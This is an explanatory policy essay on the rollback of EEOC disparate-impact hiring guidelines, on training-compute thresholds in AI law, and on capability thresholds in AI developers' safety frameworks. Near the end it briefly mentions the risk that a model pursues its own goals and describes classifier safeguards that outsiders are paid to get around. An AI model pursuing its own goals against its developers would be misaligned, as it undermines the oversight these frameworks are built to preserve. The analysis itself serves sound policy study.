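The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle in *Washington v. Davis* that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. The government may not discriminate by race or push private employers to do so. An employer that must defend any practice that excludes one group more than another, whatever the likely motive, can often avoid legal trouble by tracking and adjusting its racial totals. The office's main example is New Haven, which discarded its firefighters' exams. The office concludes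 that the EEOC had turned Title VII into "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

When a statute's wording fairly allows two readings, courts prefer the one that avoids a constitutional problem. The office therefore proposes treating disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, an idea it takes from Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. If a requirement excludes many Black applicants and has no sensible purpose, the employer may have wanted to exclude them. The office models its proposal on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

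On this view, business necessity is easy to prove because a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are related to the job. An employer would be liable only for a requirement with no plausible connection to the work.

Plaintiffs would also have to show, starting with their first court filing, that the particular practice caused the disparity and that outside factors did not. It is unclear how much this would change. In *Griggs*, segregated schooling had produced much of the gap in diplomas, but Duke Power's diploma requirement made that gap a barrier to jobs, and a court could call either the schooling or the requirement the cause.

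Finally, plaintiffs would have to identify an alternative that excludes fewer people and serves the employer "just as well", including on cost. If the two sides could reasonably disagree about its cost or effectiveness, the employer would win. Sackett and colleagues estimated that a combination of selection methods predicts job performance only slightly less well without a cognitive test. An applicant who proposed dropping the test would probably still lose over that small difference, no matter how many more Black applicants the employer would then hire.

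If the office is right about these limits, employers rarely need a validation study. The office calls the validation rules "atextual" because Title VII does not mention validation, and says they demand far more than the statute does. It also objects that the guidelines require employers to trace a disparity to its source, although under the statute that is the plaintiff's task. This is the office's best point against the 1978 text, which the agencies never updated after Congress settled the burdens of proof in 1991.

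The office never mentions the four-fifths rule. It says in a footnote that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the guidelines inject race into nearly every decision. But the 80 percent line exists to keep small differences out of the inquiry. The office attacked the duty to validate, and without that duty the threshold has little effect. It could easily have attacked the 80 percent figure as arbitrary instead, since the record gives so little reason for it.

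### Replies from the 1991 act and the courts

The presumption that tests are job-related is the hardest part of the argument to reconcile with the 1991 act. The act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it defines "demonstrate" to include persuading the court. The presumption moves much of that burden back to the plaintiff, as the Supreme Court did in *Wards Cove*. Congress passed the act partly to undo that change.

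The office has more room to argue about the meaning of "business necessity", which the act leaves undefined. But Congress said it was codifying the concept from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Even in *Wards Cove*, the Court said that a practice must serve the employer's goals "in a significant way" and "a mere insubstantial justification" was not enough. A merely convenient practice might fail that test, so the office's standard is looser than the *Wards Cove* standard that Congress set aside.

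Under the act, plaintiffs can also win in either of two ways. They can show a disparate impact that the employer fails to justify, or they can offer a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel describes this correctly near the start of its opinion, but ends by calling evidence of an alternative one of the "essential prerequisites" for any liability. Under that requirement, an applicant would have to prove that a less discriminatory test existed even if the employer could not justify the one it used. When quoting the provision, the office also adds the phrase "equally effective" in brackets, which is not in the act. The addition has some support from *Ricci*, in which Justice Kennedy wrote of an "equally valid" alternative.

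*Griggs* is difficult to reconcile with the office's presumption that requirements like Duke Power's diploma and aptitude tests are lawful. The office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, a narrower ground for the ruling that some critics of *Griggs* would have preferred. But the Court ruled against the company even though it accepted the finding that the company had not intended to discriminate.

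The office takes many of its limits from a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The Court warned in that case that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. But it upheld disparate impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, and said that such liability "has always been properly limited in key respects". Under Title VII, an employer can already answer the statistics by justifying its practice.

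The opinion guides the executive branch, but courts do not have to follow it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's. The office cites this decision against the EEOC's guidelines, but the decision applies equally to the office's own reading. Lower courts must follow *Griggs* and *Albemarle* until the Supreme Court overrules them.

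The Court might do so. Congress also prohibited certain discriminatory results in the Voting Rights Act, yet the Court still required a strong inference of intent in *Callais*. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, compared the new burden to proving a racial motive. The office's opinion is therefore more convincing as a prediction of how the Court may rule than as an account of what Congress wrote in 1991.

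### Where the withdrawal stood in December 2026

In its July 2026 agenda, the EEOC divided the guidelines into two parts. The interpretive part contains the four-fifths rule and the validation standards. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding this part, effective January 2027, and had not opened the rule to public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission went to the White House for review in October. As of December 9, there was no news that a final rule had been published, so the interpretive part appeared to still be in force at the EEOC.

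Interpretive rules do not bind anyone, which is why judges could ignore the four-fifths rule and why agencies can generally withdraw such rules without asking for comments. The EEOC could therefore drop the guidelines with much less procedure than the agencies had needed to adopt them in 1978.

The record-keeping requirements are different because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules about records. Employers must keep the information needed to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group. In January 2025 the agency sought to extend these requirements for three years, in a notice titled *Agency Information Collection Activities*. Eighteen months later it planned to propose ending them, which requires public comment. Ending them could matter more than losing the 80 percent figure, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who applied.

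The EEOC's rescission does not cover the other agencies that adopted the guidelines, but two of them have acted separately. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) repealed the department's copy, effective October 26. That copy bound federal contractors under a 1965 presidential order, which Trump revoked on his second day in office. The department also noted that since 1968 its rules had required an affirmative action plan for contracts of $50,000 or more, with no adjustment for inflation. By 2026 that sum was worth roughly a tenth as much, so the requirement reached much smaller contracts in real terms than it had at first.

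The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which took over federal hiring from the Civil Service Commission, also removed the guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives July 31 as the effective date. OPM still requires selection procedures to be job-related and based on sound job analysis, but federal agencies must meet that requirement without the detailed instructions of 1978. The Justice Department, the remaining original adopter, is unlikely to enforce guidelines that its own lawyers consider unconstitutional.

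On December 8, the EEOC voted to stop collecting the annual reports in which large companies counted their workers by race, ethnicity, sex and job category. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one. The requirement covered tens of thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The EEOC had argued in its agenda that Congress never required the reports and that they had "limited practical utility" for enforcement. It cited a 2023 estimate that the reports cost employers $273 million a year.

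The reports did not cover applicants, but they let investigators compare a company's workforce with those of similar employers. Economists such as Conrad Miller also used them to study how employers responded to federal rules. The law firm Seyfarth calls them the government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on the workforce. Without them, it will be harder to measure the effect of withdrawing the guidelines.

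| Rule | What it rests on | Position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC's interpretive guidelines, including the four-fifths rule | The agency's reading of Title VII | Rescission sent for White House review; no final rule reported |
| EEOC's record-keeping rules for selection | Binding EEOC regulation | Rescission planned, after public comment |
| Annual workforce reports | Binding EEOC regulation | EEOC has voted to end them |
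| Labor Department's copy of the guidelines | Presidential order of 1965 | Repealed |
| OPM's references to the guidelines | OPM regulation | Removed |
| Disparate impact in employment | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Unchanged |

### What employers lose and what they still owe

A rejected applicant can still sue under Title VII. The applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but the agency can close it and issue a notice that allows a lawsuit. The applicant does lose a federal investigator who could demand records and analyze them for free. Hiring a lawyer and a statistician to do the same work is expensive, so fewer applicants may sue.

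Suppose an employer uses a reading test with an impact ratio of 0.65 and has paid for a validation study that follows the guidelines. Until 2025, the employer could show the study to a federal investigator or a judge, who would know which standards to apply. After the rescission, the employer is unlikely to face a federal investigation, but if an applicant sues, it must still prove that the test is job-related. The National Law Review describes this as losing a safe harbour while the liability remains. Following the guidelines never guaranteed victory in court, as Boston learned with its lieutenants' exam, but it was an accepted method of proof. An employer that never validated its tests loses much less from the rescission and benefits from weaker enforcement.

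The EEOC's withdrawal of its affirmative action guidelines, which took effect on July 6, followed the same pattern. Title VII still protects employers for what they did in good-faith reliance on the guidelines before that date, but Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that they can no longer use the guidelines as a defence for later actions. The Supreme Court's decision in *Weber*, which allowed some voluntary affirmative action programs, is still precedent, though the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have undermined it.

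Employers also cannot rely on the office's opinion in place of the old defence. The Justice Department tells businesses that they can use aptitude tests and background checks without fear that different results between groups will alone violate Title VII. But the statutory protection covers the EEOC's interpretations, not the Justice Department's, and a judge may disagree with the office. The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, so it does not help Workday against the age claim in *Mobley*.

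When a federal appeals court accepts a gap of about two standard deviations as enough for a prima facie case, the EEOC cannot withdraw that decision. The four-fifths rule has less support from precedent because most courts treated it as the agencies' rule of thumb. Similarly, the EEOC voted in autumn 2026 to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, but *Green*, the 1975 railroad case, is still binding in the Eighth Circuit.

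State law may preserve the four-fifths rule. California's employment regulations have long adopted the Uniform Guidelines by citing the 1978 federal text, so the rule could remain official in the state where it began. State rules on AI hiring tools, such as those in Illinois, also apply regardless of what the EEOC does. A company that hires in many states may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

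The professional habit of calculating the four-fifths ratio does not depend on any of these laws. Industrial psychologists have their own standards for validation, and software vendors have built the 0.80 threshold into their products. The National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records and continue analyzing their workforce data, because a future administration could restore the guidelines. It also advises them to do this through their lawyers so that the results stay confidential. Many companies may therefore go on calculating the ratio while applicants, investigators and researchers see fewer of the results.

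## 2023–2025: Computing power as a legal threshold for AI

In 2023, lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most capable AI models used training compute as the threshold. They needed a threshold that would apply early, ideally before a company had trained the model, and nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute as the legal threshold. A large training run ties up thousands of chips, so a developer has to plan it carefully and can calculate beforehand, at little cost, roughly how many operations it will take. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Because operations cost money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

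Compute also roughly tracked ability. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its developer uses more compute, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. The compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010. A developer that cut its compute to escape regulation would, with the same methods, get a weaker model, whereas it could lower its score on a particular benchmark with much less loss of ability.

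Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities, and its abilities predict risk, but none of these predictions is reliable. Some abilities appear suddenly, and a few get worse for a while as models grow. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

### Estimating the count

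The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. For a standard large language model, it gives this approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

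A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

This amount of training compute is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer could have trained the model on up to about 4.1 trillion tokens before reaching the European threshold and about 41 trillion before reaching the American one.

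The other method starts from the hardware, and the developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, the operations each chip can perform per second and the share of that capacity used. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, assumes a chip that performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. On those assumptions, the example takes about 13 million chip-hours, or 34 days on 16,000 chips, and costs about $26 million.

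There is some room to dispute whether a model near the threshold has crossed it. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard, but not the compute used for safety tests or failed experiments. These uncertainties matter less than the disputes over who counts as a job applicant, because when compute grows fourfold in a year, a 30 percent error equals a few months' growth.

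### Where the numbers came from

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about any planned or current training above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the model from theft, and what their safety tests had found (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

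Under the order, these figures applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order's 10^26 threshold counted total operations, although *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, described it as operations per second. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

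The EU gave a little more explanation for its threshold. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models; the Council and Parliament added one later. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and that reaching it costs tens of millions of euros. Clark's estimate was lower, about $10 million, but it covers only chip rental and an allowance for failed runs. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

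In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which added a cost threshold to the computing threshold. It covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An earlier version also covered any model with abilities similar to those that 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered the removal of this test the change that most weakened the bill. The test would have kept up with more efficient training methods, but developers would have had to guess what a hypothetical 2024 model could do.

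The price condition would have mattered more over time as computing became cheaper. Using optimistic rental prices, Clark put the bare cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $70 million, as did Heim and Koessler. At that rate, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the price condition would already have been harder to meet than the compute condition. Heim and Koessler report that chips had been doubling in cost-effectiveness about every two years. If they doubled again, the same money would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the compute figure starting in 2027, but not the price, which was indexed to inflation.

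Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026) reports his objection that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses SB 1047's 10^26 figure without its price condition.

| Measure | Threshold in operations | Effect of crossing it | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
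| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data | Ban on certain investments | Took effect January 2025 |

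### How much evidence stood behind them

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, observe that Europe and the United States chose different thresholds without explaining why. One can partly infer the reasons from the computing power used to train the leading models. Europe set its threshold, 10^25 operations, around the level of the best models of the day, while Biden set his, 10^26, above them. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in Europe had officially crossed 10^25, and researchers estimated that a few others had, including GPT-4. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

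Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended the higher threshold of 10^26 by saying that companies had already tested existing models for highly hazardous abilities, and that those models were known to be unable to cause critical harm. This argument supports a threshold above the models of 2024, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10^26, and it would have supported 5 × 10^25 about as well. The European aim of capturing the most advanced models also fits any number that the same few models exceeded. Both figures are arbitrary in the sense described earlier for the 80 percent threshold.

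The practical difference between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations is smaller than the factor of ten suggests, because at fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. The main effect of choosing the higher threshold was to delay by about that long the point at which the law would first apply to any model.

The biological thresholds are harder to defend. Biden's order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one. The Treasury Department, under the same president, later set it only ten times lower in its investment rule. The order's reporting duty and the Treasury's ban can reasonably have different thresholds, but that doesn't explain why the gap between biological and general models should shrink a hundredfold. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits specialized biological tools at all, because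 data quality matters much more for these tools and researchers have not established scaling laws for them.

The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. This threshold is the best documented, though it is one of the least discussed. The Commission's guidelines show the calculations for eight models of roughly a billion parameters, which used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Officials changed the figure after deciding that their first set of examples relied too heavily on academic models. A threshold of 2 × 10^23 would fit the data equally well, but outsiders can see this because the guidelines include the data.

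### The European presumption in practice

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must estimate a model's compute before the main training run, so its duty to notify the Commission can begin before the model exists. To rebut the presumption of systemic risk, the provider must show that the model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Safeguards are not grounds for rebuttal, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs ongoing assessment. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the rebuttal.

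The level of ability that counts as "most advanced" changes over time, as the guidelines confirm. A model just above the 10^25 threshold may have been among the most advanced in 2024 and well behind two years later, so its provider's case for rebuttal gets stronger each year the threshold stays the same. Heim and Koessler infer that the European Commission will have to keep changing the threshold. The Commission has the power to do so, but its text of the law as of July 27, 2026 still has 10^25, even though the EU amended other parts of the act that year.

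The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it, considering factors such as the number of users. A panel of scientists can prompt a designation by issuing an alert. A provider may ask for reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. Section 4D of the hiring guidelines also allowed exceptions both above and below the four-fifths threshold.

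Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### What the count misses

Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using measures of computing power as a proxy for risk. Critics discussing what has changed since then have focused on three ways a developer can get more capability from the same number of counted operations.

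Better methods are the oldest way to get the same performance from less computation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind researchers that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. With the same number of parameters, that means less than a sixth of the operations. If the saving held for very large models, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations using about 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25.

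Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves compute, and the European rules count only part of the compute it relies on. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data for a 30-billion-parameter model, which trains on 10 trillion tokens in total. Training the smaller model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and generating the data takes about 0.8 × 10^24. Both count, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model do not count. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, did cover some distilled models, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

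The rule for companies that modify someone else's model leaves a similar gap. Under the guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test.

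The most serious challenge comes from inference compute, which a model uses after training to answer questions. A developer can let a model reason at length or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it. Older models could not make good use of much extra inference compute, but the paper reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning-puzzle competition, in which performance had not yet leveled off after a 10,000-fold increase. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that a model can learn to benefit from extra inference compute with very little additional training.

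By September 2026, none of the compute thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attached any duty to inference. As an illustration, the paper suggests that an ability which once required 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 research estimating that improvements after the main training run were worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds falls within that range. Heim and Koessler expected such gains to stay limited and the main training run to keep determining which models led. The ARC results make that expectation look less safe than it did in 2024.

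If the count included inference, a model's legal status would depend on what customers asked it to do, because the same model may answer one question in a second and work on another for days. Developers could no longer know before training whether the law applied, and giving them that knowledge was the main reason for counting operations.

A fixed threshold covers more and more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Many of them will be ordinary by then. The growing number of harmless models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, despite the case for lowering it as training becomes more efficient.

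### A filter, not a measure of danger

Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms but still defend using a compute threshold, though only as an "initial filter". They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. If testing shows that the model is harmless, they would let the developer drop its precautions. They compare this with the EU's rules for online platforms, which require a risk assessment from any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without assuming that a platform becomes dangerous when it reaches that number.

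*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point by comparing a rule's burdens with its benefits. If a law only requires companies to register their models, a badly placed threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some of them, but the government still learns much more about what the industry is building. A law that banned certain uses of a model would need better evidence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, told the Associated Press that the thresholds might not capture exactly what lawmakers wanted, but that this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

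Using a threshold only as a filter, to select cases for closer review, is a good answer to the complaint that the number is arbitrary. The 80 percent figure is as arbitrary as 10^25, but it did little harm when investigators used it to choose which employers to examine. It did more harm when falling below it also obliged an employer to validate its tests. Similarly, 10^26 was easy to justify in Biden's order, which mostly required reports. The EU threshold has greater consequences, because a provider above it must also reduce the risks it finds and secure its model against theft. Heim and Koessler want the EU's code of practice to tie those measures to test results instead, leaving the compute threshold as a filter.

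The defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the line, because they trigger no inquiry that could reveal the mistake. The Commission can still designate such a model if it hears about it. Biden's order had no comparable procedure for a single model, so the Commerce Department would have had to change the technical conditions for everyone.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will deliberately stop training just short of the threshold. This is gaming only if the developer makes up the difference through distillation or extra computation at inference, since otherwise the model is weaker. Both are now standard ways to improve a model, so an outsider could rarely tell whether the developer was trying to avoid the law.

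A compute threshold meant as a filter can also take on other legal uses. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might use compute as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen harm. A developer might then argue that its model used too little compute for harm to be foreseeable, much as Memphis argued that an impact ratio of 0.83 ruled out adverse impact. Biden's executive order has been revoked, but its temporary threshold is now in state statutes, including California's and New York's.

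## 2023–2026: Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Counting operations can identify a model for review, but someone must then assess what the model can do and decide what precautions it needs. The largest developers make those decisions under safety frameworks they write themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their own thresholds, which employers could not do with the Uniform Guidelines.

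### From a harm to a safeguard

A framework starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that kills a great many people. The developer identifies what prevents such attacks today, such as how few people know how to make the weapon, and describes an AI ability that would remove that obstacle. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the lower biology threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

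Testing that ability directly would mean helping people build weapons, so the developer chooses substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory work or trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. How well these substitutes measure the real danger is a separate problem. Because a model can improve between rounds of testing, the developer also needs a warning level, which is a result that falls short of the dangerous ability but is close enough that the developer should start preparing for it.

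In the last step, developers tie safeguards to the threshold. At the lower biology threshold, Anthropic screens questions and answers with classifiers, which are separate AI systems. It exempts some trusted users from this screening, pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

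### The thresholds side by side

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significantly helps people with basic training to make and use a catastrophic weapon. Higher: replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel one | High: helps novices create a known threat. Critical: enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |
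| Cyber | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could automate any Google team working on AI at a similar cost |

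Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some domains, according to an update to its announcement of the framework's previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The companies' thresholds are most similar for biology. They differ so much for cybersecurity that a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level without that alone crossing any Anthropic threshold.

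Few of these thresholds contain a number. In Anthropic's AI research threshold, a "competitive" cost is one within a factor of five of the human cost, and doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the threshold requires roughly that much in a single year.

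Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline for its higher biology threshold, the best AI models of 2023. It asks whether a team could now do without a specialist it would have needed if it had only those models. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the one before it, each might add only a little, and these small gains could add up to a dangerous capability without any model crossing the threshold.

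### The early numbers

The first frameworks used more numeric rules. Anthropic's 2023 warning sign for autonomous ability was a model completing at least half of a short list of tasks, where one success in ten attempts counted as completing a task. Developers also scheduled tests by growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI planned to test again after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. All three wanted warning before a dangerous ability arrived, so the different multiples suggest that none had strong evidence for its own.

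Anthropic combined its fourfold testing interval with a sixfold buffer, meaning that the warning sign was supposed to appear while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model only just avoided the warning sign, Anthropic would test it again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, when the model would still need 1.5 times as much to become dangerous. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, the buffer would last about ten months and the remaining factor of 1.5 about two.

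In October 2024, Anthropic reported four shortfalls in its first year of following its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed its autonomy tasks without updating the policy, and tested models without some basic techniques for drawing out their abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models meaningfully less safe.

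Anthropic then raised the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its staff to test often instead of testing well. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and a requirement to use 1 percent of training compute to draw out the model's abilities. In their place, it required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best tests available at the time.

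Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. An outsider would find that judgment much harder to check than whether a test was three days late.

### Redefined, dropped and made conditional

| Date | Change | Developer's stated reason |
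|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompts more testing | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops treating persuasion as a tracked risk | Its other policies cover persuasion |
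| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security must stop | The main biology risk comes from many users getting past the filters, not from theft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to meet its full safety standard regardless of competitors | A company that pauses alone may leave less careful companies in the lead |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To track the threat more closely |
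| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold | To capture only the start of dramatic self-accelerating progress |

Anthropic made the most important change to its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to stop if the safeguards were not ready.

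Anthropic now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit" to following on its own. It argues that overall risk depends on every developer. In its view, if one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

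Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Both conditions require knowing what secretive companies are building, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this knowledge. Neither commitment applies if one rival is close behind and careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in circumstances the commitments don't cover.

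OpenAI had taken a similar step ten months earlier. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the think tank GovAI, weighs the honesty of admitting what one company can't do alone against the danger that other developers will weaken their own commitments. It finds that the new policy leaves room for both learning and retreat. Honesty matters because a promise that a company expects to break misleads the public. But Anthropic could have kept the promise until the situation it feared arose, and changed it then.

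The AI research threshold has changed most often. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it issued the rewritten policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, only one that AI would meet by replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

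This looks like moving the threshold as a model reached it. In Anthropic's defence, the lower threshold mainly required a written case about the risk that a model would pursue its own goals, and the company now covers that subject in its regular risk reports.

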